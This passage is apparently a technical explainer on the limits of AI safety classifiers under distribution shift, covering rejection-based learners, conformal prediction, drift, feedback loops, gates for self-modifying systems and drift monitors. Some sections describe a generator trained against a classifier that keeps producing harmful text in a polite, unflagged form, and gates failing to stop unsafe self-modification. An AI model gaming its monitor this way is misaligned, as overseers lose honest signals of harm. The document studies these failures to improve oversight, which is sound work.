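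The required sample is large. With n texts from each side and a VC dimension of v, the proof limits the source rejection rate to about √[8v log(2n)/n] and the target error to twice that. For a linear probe on 4,096 numbers and a million texts from each side, the limits are 69% and 138%, and an error limit above 100% guarantees nothing. Reducing the first limit to 1% would take about 7.7 billion labelled texts. Even a classifier with a VC dimension of 10 would need about 14 million. A better algorithm could improve the constants, but for some hypothesis classes the sum of the two rates can't shrink faster than √(v/n).

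The learner may also reject most of the new texts. Its rejection rate on the target is at most its rejection rate on the source plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference any detector can achieve between its flagging rates on the two distributions. For human and model text, that distance is probably at least 0.76, so the guarantee allows the learner to reject three quarters of the new generator's outputs. Texts that have become only slightly more common are better protected. If the learner rejects 0.1% of source texts, then rejected texts that are at most five times likelier under the target than under the source make up at most 0.5% of the target.

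Harm labels raise two further problems. First, annotators make mistakes. If the best classifier in H contradicts a share η of the labels, Goldwasser and colleagues show that errors and rejections can't in general be reduced below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. Second, the guarantee, like the earlier bounds, limits wrong verdicts as a share of all target texts. If only 0.1% of those texts are harmful, a classifier could miss every harmful one and still meet an error limit of 1%. Lowering the error limit to 0.01% would take about 100 times as many labels if the limit on source rejections stayed the same.

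The company also has to decide what to do with a rejected text. Passing it may let harm through, and blocking it may be a false alarm. Sending it to a person solves both problems, but that person is then labelling the new generator's text.

### Accepting or rejecting the new generator as a whole

Step 2 of Rejectron is hard to compute. It requires finding the classifier in H with the fewest errors on a data set, and no efficient method is known for this even with linear classifiers and noisy labels. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a computer can deliver in reasonable time. Their learner accepts or rejects the whole target distribution, subject to two conditions that must hold with high probability:

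- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the unlabelled source and target distributions are identical, the learner accepts.

If no classifier in H is always right, the error limit becomes a constant multiple of the joint error λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner in this setting can avoid a dependence on λ.

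Their main method compares the source and target averages of every product of up to k features, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃, and rejects if any average differs noticeably. If they all match, it fits a degree-k polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the verdict.

The method works when two polynomials enclose the correct rule, one never above it and the other never below it, and the average squared gap between them is small on the source. That squared gap is also a polynomial, so matching averages ensure that its average is small on the target too. Because the polynomials enclose the rule everywhere, no assumption about the target is necessary.

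Linear classifiers through the origin allow a faster check. The learner estimates the boundary very precisely from source labels, then counts the target texts in the narrow region where the remaining candidate boundaries disagree. If there are few, the classifier's verdicts on the rest are reliable.

The running times depend on the number of features, d.

| Rule for the correct labels | Assumed source distribution | Running time |
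|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary through the origin | Log-concave (which includes bell curves), equally spread in every direction | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Any linear boundary, no label noise | Standard bell curve | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision tree of size s | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Intersection of ℓ linear boundaries | Standard bell curve or random bits | About d^O(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Any convex region | Standard bell curve | At least 2^Ω(d) |

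The last row is a proof that the problem is hard. Convex regions can be learned much faster when there is no distribution shift, so the difficulty comes from having to certify the result on new data. The exponents in the middle rows also matter for text. If the features are the 4,096 numbers in a guard model's hidden state, the comparison covers about 8.4 million averages for products of up to two features and 12 trillion for products of up to four.

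Later work has widened the range of feasible classes. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) reduces the computation needed to test classifiers defined by intersections of linear boundaries, when neither label is too rare. After training, checking a new population takes polynomial time. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient methods for simple neural networks that predict a number, including a polynomial-time method for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. A guard model has dozens of layers and a different architecture, so these results don't cover it.

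Rejecting individual texts has also become feasible for more classes of rules. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a polynomial with much larger values on target texts than on source texts, then rejects the texts that cause the difference. The algorithm handles rules that flag a text if it meets every condition on any one of several lists. For rules of size s, it runs in time d^O(log² s), while the previous best was about d^O(√s). It assumes that the source consists of random bits.

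Label noise still weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose that the best classifier overall has a 1% error on both source and target texts, no classifier in H does better on the source, and the learner may reject 5% of source texts. The upper limit on target error is then 1% + (1% + 1%)/5% = 41%, plus ε.

All of these efficient methods assume something about the source distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. They show how to turn any efficient learner that accepts or rejects a whole distribution into one that accepts or rejects individual texts. Accepting or rejecting individual texts was already known to be hard without assumptions about the source. An efficient method for either task without such assumptions, even with only linear classifiers, would therefore solve a long-open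 learning problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable.

They also found that a learner can learn linear classifiers efficiently, with no assumptions about either distribution, if it can ask for the correct label of any point it chooses before seeing the target. For a probe, however, such a point is a list of 4,096 numbers. An annotator can only label text, and there may be no text that produces those numbers.

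Completeness also guarantees little to a company that changes generators, because a learner may reject after any change, even one that leaves the classifier's accuracy intact. Two simple statistics can separate human text from model text in most cases, so a learner that compares averages would probably reject a change from one to the other. It is more likely to accept a minor update to the same model.

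### How much a few target labels are worth

Labels from the new generator remove the need to guess, but the old labels may still reduce how many the company needs. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure this with a transfer exponent, ρ. Let e_S(h) and e_T(h) be the excess errors of h on source and target, meaning how much worse it does than the best classifier in H. The exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

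C · e_S(h) ≥ e_T(h)^ρ for every h in H.

If ρ is 1, the excess error on the target is at most a fixed multiple of the excess error on the source. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a classifier whose error rate is within 1 percentage point of the best on the source may be 10 percentage points worse than the best on the target.

They assume that the best classifier for the source is also the best for the target. With n_S source labels, n_T target labels and little label noise, the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee is then roughly the smaller of

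(v/n_S)^(1/ρ) and v/n_T.

For a linear probe on 4,096 numbers, a million source labels are worth about a million target labels if ρ is 1, but only about 64,000 if ρ is 2 and 26,000 if ρ is 3. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives the source's effective sample size as n_S^(1/ρ). When ρ is 2, 100 times as many source labels therefore help only as much as ten times as many target labels.

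The formula takes the smaller of two terms, so up to constant factors the company could ignore the less informative data set. It doesn't know in advance which one that is, but Hanneke and Kpotufe show that it can do about as well by choosing the classifier with the lowest target error among those with a low source error. The company doesn't need to know ρ to do this.

The exponent ρ can be small even when the divergence is large. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2 for source texts and between 0 and 1 for target texts, and the correct threshold is ½. A threshold of 1 is wrong on 25% of the source and 50% of the target. A bound that adds this 25-point gap can't go below 25%, however many source labels there are. But every threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, so ρ is 1 and source labels are almost as useful as target labels.

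Transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other. Old labels can be more useful than new ones when the source contains many texts close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Difficult borderline cases might therefore improve a classifier more than the same number of ordinary outputs from the new generator.

But if H can either flag or pass the new form in the two-worlds example without changing its verdicts on source texts, no finite ρ exists. A classifier can be perfect on the source and wrong about all of the new form, so source labels can't show which verdict on the new form is right. Also, if the best source classifier isn't the best on the target, its excess error on the target sets a floor that more source labels can't lower, and that floor could be high after a policy change.

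### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of a single verdict. For a safety classifier, the set may contain "harmful", "harmless" or both. Coverage of 90% means the set contains the correct label with probability at least 90%, averaged over new texts and the random choice of calibration data.

The method needs labelled calibration texts that the classifier hasn't trained on. It gives each one a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. With 99 calibration texts and 90% coverage, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. For a new text, the prediction set includes every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. The guarantee requires the new text and the calibration texts to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Under that assumption,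 the guarantee holds for any classifier, although a poor one will often return both labels.

Coverage is an average, so it can be high even when a method misses most harmful texts. If 1% of texts are harmful, a method that always returns "harmless" has 99% coverage. A company can avoid this by calibrating on harmful texts alone, so that the prediction set includes "harmful" for at least 90% of future harmful texts. This still works under label shift, because the distribution of harmful texts stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes a weighted method for label shift that Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2021.

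Under covariate shift, the calibration texts no longer represent the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by the text's density ratio. Calibration text i gets the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)],

where x is the new text. The new text's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinitely high score. The cutoff is the lowest score at which the shares add up to at least 90%.

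They tested this on measurements of aircraft wing sections, with five features per example and a target coverage of 90%. When they changed how often different examples occurred, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% of the correct values. With the true density ratios as weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, though it varied more between trials. They attribute this to a smaller effective sample size, which a common rule of thumb puts at

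(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If one calibration text has nearly all the weight, this is close to 1, however many texts the company labelled.

The theorem requires density ratios that are either correct or all wrong by the same factor. Because a common factor cancels out, the company can use the ratios for all texts even when it calibrates on harmful texts alone. Other errors can change the cutoff, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also states that correct coverage requires knowing the ratio exactly or approximating it well, which is difficult with many features.

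The method could be useless for text even with the true ratios. With 1,000 calibration texts whose weights average 1, a new text with a weight above about 111 has more than a tenth of the total weight. The cutoff is then infinite, so the set contains both labels. Density ratios for whole texts can reach the hundreds of millions. A set that always contains both labels has perfect coverage but doesn't help anyone decide what to block.

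### The routes compared

When harmful texts take a form that the source lacks, only abstaining or collecting new labels can help.

| Route | What must hold | What it guarantees | Prospects on a new generator's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Covariate shift, with known and modest density ratios | An estimate of the target error and miss rate | Poor for whole texts, because the ratios are too large |
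| Label-shift correction | Harmful and harmless texts each keep their distribution | The old miss rate still applies, and the new harm rate can be estimated | Reasonable for a change of users, poor for a change of generator |
| Rejecting individual texts | H contains the correct rule, with almost no label noise | Few wrong verdicts among accepted texts, for any target | Handles new forms, but may reject most outputs |
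| Rejecting the whole target | A simple class and a simple source distribution | Low error if the learner accepts | Plausible for probes after minor updates, but not available for guard models |
| Some target labels | Source and target share a best classifier, if old labels are to help | Error close to the best in H | Good, though the old labels may add little |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Covariate shift, with known density ratios | The set contains the correct label at the chosen rate, on average | Poor, because most sets may contain both labels |

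## What happens when the model keeps changing, partly in response to the classifier?

The guarantees so far cover a single change from one source to one target. Real generators change repeatedly, partly because developers use the classifier's scores to filter outputs and train new versions. A classifier can keep up with slow drift if it has a steady supply of labels. Feedback from the classifier is harder to handle, because it can reduce the flag rate to zero while much of the harm remains.

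### How much old data to keep

Suppose a company labels outputs one at a time while the generator slowly changes, and retrains its classifier on the latest m labels. If m is small, the result depends heavily on chance. If m is large, many of the labels describe how the generator used to write. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, derive a bound that makes this trade-off precise. Let Δ be the most that the error of any classifier in H can change between one labelled text and the next, and let v be the VC dimension of H. Leaving out constant factors, the retrained classifier's error exceeds the lowest error in H by at most

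√(v/m) + mΔ.

The sum is smallest when m is (v/4Δ²)^(1/3), and it then equals about 1.9 (vΔ)^(1/3).

Bartlett introduced this kind of drift in 1992. Long later proved that an error of order (vΔ)^(1/3) is achievable, and Barve and Long proved that no method can improve on that order in general. They measured drift by how much the probabilities of texts change. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's Δ is never larger than their measure, and can be much smaller, because it ignores changes that don't affect any classifier's error.

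The drift has to be very slow for the bound to be useful. To keep the excess error to five percentage points, a classifier with a VC dimension of 10 can tolerate a Δ of about two in a million, and should train on the latest 9,000 labels. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can tolerate a Δ of about 4.5 in a billion, and should train on about the latest 3.7 million labels.

Δ is the drift per label, so a company can reduce it by labelling faster. But because of the cube root, halving the excess error takes eight times as many labels per day. Drift affects estimates of the miss rate more, since only harmful texts count towards them. If 1% of the labelled texts are harmful and they drift as fast as the rest, the generator changes 100 times as much between one harmful text and the next. The limit on the estimate's error is then about 4.6 times as large.

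In practice nobody knows Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method that has nearly the same guarantee without it. The method starts with r = 1, using only the latest labeled text. At each step, it compares every classifier's error on the latest r texts with its error on the latest 2r. If the largest difference is small enough to be chance, the method doubles r, and otherwise it stops. The final error limit is within a constant factor of the limit for the best choice of r. However, finding the classifier whose error changed most can be hard for a rich H, and the method still needs a stream of fresh labels.

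### Following the drift without labels

If the model changes gradually, unlabelled texts from the stages between the training data and the target can help. In gradual self-training, the current classifier labels texts from the next stage, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the process repeats until it reaches the target.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested self-training on a model that classified students in American yearbook portraits as male or female. A model trained on photos from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photos from those years, but 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised this to 77%. Self-training in stages through the 14,000 unlabelled photos from the years between raised it to 84%.

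Their theorem covers linear classifiers with limited weights. Let ρ be the furthest that any example has to move between two stages, and let 1/R be the margin, the distance that training tries to keep between the examples and the decision boundary. If ρ is smaller than the margin, then

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × old loss + α* + sampling error,

where α* is the lowest loss that any of these classifiers can achieve at the new stage. The loss also penalises correct verdicts that are close to the boundary, so the error rate is never higher than the loss.

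The factor in front of the old loss is at least 2, so the limit on the loss grows exponentially with the number of stages. If ρ is half the margin, the factor is 4, and a starting loss of 0.1% can lead to a limit of 26% after three stages and over 100% after four, even with unlimited unlabelled texts. A better proof wouldn't remove the exponential growth, because Kumar and colleagues also construct cases where the actual loss doubles every two stages until it reaches 50%.

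*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) proves an error limit that grows only linearly, under different assumptions. Apart from sampling error, the limit is the source error plus a constant times the total distance travelled over all the stages. This doesn't show that gradual self-training is better than leaving the classifier alone, because the same paper proves a limit of the same form for a classifier that never adapts. That classifier's error rises by at most a constant times the direct distance from source to target, which can't exceed the total distance travelled. The evidence that gradual self-training is better comes from experiments and from Kumar and colleagues' theorem.

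Two of Kumar and colleagues' assumptions fit generators poorly. First, the harm rate has to stay the same at every stage, but a new release can easily change it. Second, every example has to move a short distance at each stage. A company that moves 10% of its traffic to a new model, then 20%, and so on changes the overall distribution slowly, but each text from the new model is as unfamiliar on the first day as on the last. When Kumar and colleagues mixed in target images gradually in this way, gradual self-training didn't help.

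### Are model releases steps or jumps?

Most changes to a generator's weights come in discrete updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers freeze a model's weights before release and update them in separate phases. Users' requests can still drift from day to day, and a vendor may update a hosted model without announcing it. Continual learning, in which a model's weights change while people use it, would make the drift continuous, but the article says this is still some way off for the most advanced models.

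A low average drift rate can hide a sudden jump. Suppose that a release changes some classifiers' errors by 20 percentage points, and that the company labels 100,000 texts between releases. The average Δ is then two in a million, so for a VC dimension of 10 the formula suggests an excess error of about five points. But just after the release, almost all of the recently labeled texts come from the old generator, and estimates of a classifier's error based on them can be off by 20 points. Correcting this requires labeled texts from the new generator. By the same formula, it takes about 4,000 of them to bring the sampling term down to five points, or 1.6 million for the linear probe.

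The size of a jump probably varies between releases, judging by Shire and Kim's tests of probes, although those tests reflect changes in hidden states, not in the generators' text. A developer might be able to create smaller steps by sampling text from versions of the model saved during training, but the change in the rare harmful texts would also have to be small at each step.

### What a filter leaves behind

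The simplest kind of feedback is a filter that blocks every output the classifier flags. Any harmful texts that get through are ones the classifier missed. A deterministic classifier would miss them again if rerun on the released texts, but an LLM judge whose verdicts vary between runs might catch a few.

Suppose the hypothetical classifier, with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate, filters 100,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful. The filter releases 98,060 texts, 50 of them harmful. Because the classifier missed all 50, its miss rate on the released texts is 100%, although its average error on them is only 0.05%. A company that used the same classifier to measure the remaining harm would report none.

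A second classifier can find some of the 50, but perhaps not many. The comparison of four judges showed that classifiers often make the same mistakes.

Training the generator to avoid being flagged is riskier than filtering, because it can change what the generator writes. In the earlier example, 9% of outputs were blunt and harmful, 1% polite and harmful, and the narrow classifier flagged only the blunt ones. Training could remove the blunt outputs in several ways.

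| What happens to the blunt harmful texts | Harmful share of released texts | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9% |
| A filter blocks them | 1.1% | 0% |
| Training replaces them with refusals | 1% | 0% |
| Training makes them polite but still harmful | 10% | 0% |

The last three rows have the same flag rate, although the last has about ten times as much harm as the other two. Telling them apart requires labels that don't come from the classifier.

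Research on people who respond to classifiers makes a similar distinction between real improvement and a better score. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, give the example of a loan applicant who uses savings to pay off debt because the lender's model penalises debt heavily. Older work usually assumed that such changes don't affect the applicant's true creditworthiness, but Chen and colleagues allow them to improve it. Similarly, a model that refuses instead of giving a harmful answer has really improved, while one that gives the same answer more politely has only got a better score from the classifier.

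### An early experiment on detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used classifiers to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic, then asked people to rate the results. In one method, they removed web pages with high Perspective scores from the training data. In another, they generated up to four continuations of each prompt and selected one with a low toxicity score from a separate classifier trained on Civil Comments. They also tried steering the model's hidden states away from toxicity during generation.

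When the strictest data filter was combined with choosing between continuations, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective fell from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% for non-toxic ones. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, so the methods worked to some extent.

After the strongest interventions, people judged most of the continuations that the classifier scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. Many of these false alarms mentioned an identity group. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter, 30% contained the word "gay". For that model, the classifier's scores put the chance of at least one toxic continuation at 22% for prompts in African-American English and 14% for prompts in White-aligned English, but the average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error.

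The shift towards false alarms could have happened even if Perspective classified each kind of text as well as before. Toxic text had become rarer, which lowers precision by itself. Removing the text that Perspective recognises most easily could also leave a larger share of borderline cases.

Welbl and colleagues gave their annotators extra high-scoring samples, which helps in studying false alarms but provides little evidence about toxic text with low scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether optimising against a classifier makes it miss more harmful text. It does show that very low scores stop being informative, and Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering them further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

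### Does repeated retraining settle down?

A company can respond to feedback by retraining the classifier, but the new classifier changes the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(θ) be the data distribution that results from deploying a classifier with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ). The classifier is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) produces the same classifier.

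Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable classifier:

- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction, so each round of training has a single best answer.
- The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change.
- When the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance.

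If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is ½, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is dropped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a February 2026 survey, lists the same conditions.

Suppose, for example, the company filters with the narrow classifier, then retrains using only the texts that got through. Those contain polite harmful texts but no blunt ones, so a classifier that flags only polite harm makes no errors on them. When the company deploys this classifier, blunt texts get through, and the next round of training brings back the narrow classifier. The harmful share of released texts alternates between 1.1% and 9.1%. With the broad classifier, the company would release no harmful text and wrongly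 block only 2% of outputs, but retraining never produces it, because in every round another classifier has no errors on the training data. The company can avoid this cycle by keeping the texts it blocks and labelling them too.

A stable classifier can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable classifier has the highest possible performative risk. This can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge. A company whose classifier stopped changing might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

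The conditions are also restrictive. A linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights can have a strongly convex loss, but a guard model fine-tuned in the usual way doesn't. The theorem assumes that the same classifier always leads to the same distribution, however often the company deploys it. A new generator breaks that assumption, so the theorem covers reactions to the classifier but not generator releases that would have happened anyway.

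A newer result does not require a limit on ε. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that any no-regret algorithm produces a nearly stable mixture, no matter how the data respond. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single classifier in hindsight. The mixture is a random choice among the algorithm's past classifiers. As before, the result guarantees stability but not low error.

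Without retraining, the basic domain adaptation bound still applies. Chen and colleagues take the distribution that the classifier brings about as the target. Nobody can observe this distribution before deployment, and predicting it requires assuming a model of how people or generators will respond.

They also prove limits in the other direction. If the classifier's deployment changes the harm rate from π to π′ and causes only label shift, then for a classifier whose miss rate m and false-positive rate f add up to less than 1,

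max(source error, new error) ≥ |π − π′| (m + f) / 2.

For the hypothetical classifier, a fall in the harm rate from 50% to 1% gives a lower limit of 1.5%. Its source error is already 3%, so the company learns nothing new from the limit. The more general version of this limit can be zero.

### Gates for systems that modify themselves

In some more extreme feedback loops, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that classifiers make poor gates. Let δ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts. Scrivens treats safe changes as the positive cases, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of safe changes that it accepts. Over unlimited steps, the values of δ should add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance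 that no unsafe change ever gets through. The values of TPR should also add up to infinity, so that improvement never stops.

At each step, the two rates obey

TPR ≤ C δ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1. To see why, let L(x) be how many times likelier a change x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. TPR is then the average of L(x) over unsafe changes, counting zero for those that the gate rejects. Hölder's inequality limits this average to a product of two factors. One depends on how large L(x) tends to be, and the other is a power of δ. With β = ½, for example,

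TPR ≤ √(average of L² over unsafe changes) × √δ.

If the gate sees one score per change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, C is about 1.65. The bound then implies that a gate that accepts one in 10,000 unsafe changes can accept at most 1.65% of safe ones. The best possible gate with that error rate accepts about 0.33%.

Now suppose δ shrinks as 1/n² at step n. With β = ⅔, the limit on TPR is 2.72/n^(4/3). These limits add up to less than 10 over all steps, so the gate would accept fewer than ten safe changes on average, however long the system ran. The same argument works whenever δ shrinks as 1/n^p with p above 1, provided L isn't too variable.

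The main theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay fixed, so its result comes from their overlap, not from drift. A gate that could separate the two perfectly could accept every safe change and no unsafe one. An appendix extends the result to drifting distributions whose overlap stays within a fixed bound. It gives the condition on the rate of shrinkage as p > α, where β = 1 − 1/α, but the sum converges when p > α/(α − 1).

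Another exception arises when risk shrinks more slowly. If δ is 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite, but the best classifier's TPR can sum to infinity. Scrivens acknowledges this and adds a limit for finite runs. With bell curves one standard deviation apart and values of δ that sum to 1, the best gate accepts about 87 safe changes in a million steps if every proposal is safe. Scrivens calls this ceiling universal, but its slow growth depends on the bell curves.

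Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that accepts a change only if the new parameters stay close enough to a version already known to be safe. If that version has a safety margin M, and moving the parameters by one unit changes the behaviour by at most K, then every version within a distance of M/K is safe. The verifier never accepts an unsafe change, but it requires in advance a safe starting version, a list of situations in which to check it, its margin in those situations, and a valid value for K. Moving beyond the first safe region requires checking a new starting version.

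The verifier differs less from a classifier than Scrivens suggests, because it is also a yes-or-no rule applied to the parameters. Its advantage comes from using a region known to contain no unsafe versions, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. A classifier that received the distance from the safe version as an input could apply the same rule.

The experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) add little support for the impossibility result. All 18 classifier gates tested on a small robot controller failed the two conditions, but any gate with a fixed, non-zero δ fails the first condition because its δ adds up to infinity. In a separate test with safe and unsafe examples two standard deviations apart, the best classifier accepted 86% of the safe examples and 18.5% of the unsafe ones. It counted as a failure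 because its δ was fixed and non-zero, even though it might be useful over a short run.

The verifier's guarantee is also weaker for language models. On GPT-2, Scrivens counted a change as safe if it didn't double the model's perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, not whether the text is harmful. All 50 sampled changes inside the region passed, but a sample that small can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 6%. Scrivens estimated K from sampled changes and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the guarantee of zero unsafe changes holds only if the resulting estimate is high enough.

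In the companion paper's test on Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier needed 42 new starting versions in 200 training steps, and the basic safety check found no violations. A stricter check with 50 prompts found 20 violations that the basic one had missed. If the safety check misses a problem in a starting version, the verifier can accept every nearby version with the same problem.

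## Can harmful drift be noticed without labels?

A company without labels for a new generator's outputs can still test whether they differ from earlier outputs. These tests, called drift monitors, compare incoming texts or scores with a reference sample and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. They work well when much of the text changes, but they can't show whether the classifier is making more mistakes. When harmful texts are rare, some monitors need tens of thousands of texts to detect a tenfold increase in harmful ones.

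### A change in the text and a rise in errors

The text can change without any rise in errors. In the earlier label-shift example, the generator starts to refuse more often, and the hypothetical classifier's average error falls from 1.04% to 1.00%. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) give another example in *Failing Loudly*. They trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from half of the possible angles, then applied it to photographs taken from the other half. Their tests correctly detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't fall.

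Errors can also rise while the text stays the same. If the company adds a clause to its policy, every text keeps its score, but some verdicts become wrong. No test on texts or scores can detect this change. In the earlier example of worlds A and B, a monitor might well detect the new form, but it would give the same output in both worlds, even though a classifier that passes the new form is wrong only in world A.

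In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a useful monitor should ignore benign shifts, because each unnecessary alarm wastes time and money. Ignoring them requires some measure of error, which the standard tests don't have.

### Three ways to compare old and new text

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs one number per text, such as the classifier's score. It works as follows:

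1. Score a reference sample of old texts and a sample of new ones.
2. For every possible score x, find the share of each sample that scores x or lower. Call these shares F_ref(x) and F_new(x).
3. Take the largest gap, D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.
4. Raise an alarm if D is larger than chance would produce 5% of the time.

With n texts in each sample, the threshold in the last step is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is a gap of 0.19 when n is 100.

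Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. It starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The test statistic is

MMD² = (average k among old texts) + (average k among new texts) − 2 × (average k between old and new).

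If the two distributions are the same, the three averages cancel apart from sampling noise. To measure that noise, the tester repeatedly pools the old and new texts, splits them at random, and recomputes the statistic. The tester raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. MMD can detect changes that leave the classifier's scores unchanged, such as the appearance of polite harmful texts that score as low as harmless ones. It can also react to a harmless change of topic or format.

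The remaining method, like the proxy A-distance, trains a second classifier to tell old texts from new. The tester trains it on half of each sample and checks whether its accuracy on the other half is better than guessing. With 1,000 held-out texts, an accuracy of about 53% is enough to raise an alarm. Two simple statistics can tell human from model text in most cases, so this test would almost certainly raise an alarm when a company moves a safety classifier from people's comments to a generator's outputs, even if the safety classifier works well on those outputs.

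The separating classifier is still useful in practice because it ranks the new texts by how unfamiliar they look. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the most unfamiliar ones and checking the original classifier's predictions against those labels. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the sample. The method is sensible when only a few texts can be labelled, although the classifier's accuracy on the most unfamiliar texts may differ from its accuracy on the whole sample.

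Rabanser and colleagues compared the methods on simulated changes to two image datasets. With 100 new images, KS tests on the classifier's own output probabilities detected 47% of the shifts, and the separating classifier detected 21%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 67%. The KS tests on the outputs were the best method overall, and they use probabilities a company already has. But when only 10% of the images had changed, these tests detected 25% of the shifts with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

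### Rare harm barely moves the scores

Harmful outputs usually make up far less than 10% of a generator's text. Suppose that the harm rate changes from π to π′, and that harmful and harmless texts each keep their own score distributions, F₊ and F₋. Then

F_new(x) − F_ref(x) = (π′ − π) × (F₊(x) − F₋(x)).

The last factor is between −1 and 1. If the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the gap cannot exceed 0.009, even for a classifier that separates harmful from harmless texts perfectly. Setting 1.36 × √(2/n) equal to 0.009 gives n ≈ 46,000 texts per sample, and even with that many, the chance of an alarm may be only slightly above 50%.

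The KS test is a poor choice here because its threshold has to allow for chance variation in the middle of the score distribution, where variation is largest, while harmful texts mostly affect the top end. A test that only compares the share of flagged texts needs a far smaller sample, as the first row below shows for the hypothetical classifier. In the second row, harm instead stays at 0.1% but takes a new form that the classifier always misses.

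| What changes | Largest possible gap in scores | Texts per sample, KS test | Share of texts flagged | Texts per sample, flag-rate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.009 | 46,000 | 1.09% → 1.94% | 1,600 |
| Miss rate rises from 5% to 100% | 0.001 | 3.7 million | 1.09% → 1.00% | 88,000 |

A company with heavy traffic can notice a tenfold rise in harm that its classifier recognises. The complete failure in the second row is much harder to notice because its only sign is a small drop in the flag rate, which looks like an improvement. The flag rate in the first row is also ambiguous, since a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.85% would produce the same 1.94%.

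The other two tests are also poor at detecting rare harm. If harm rises from 0.1% to 1%, a separating classifier that recognises every harmful text, and uses nothing else, is right 50.45% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing takes about 33,000 held-out texts. For MMD, the squared distance between the old and new outputs is only 0.000081 times the squared distance between harmful and harmless texts.

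### Checking continuously

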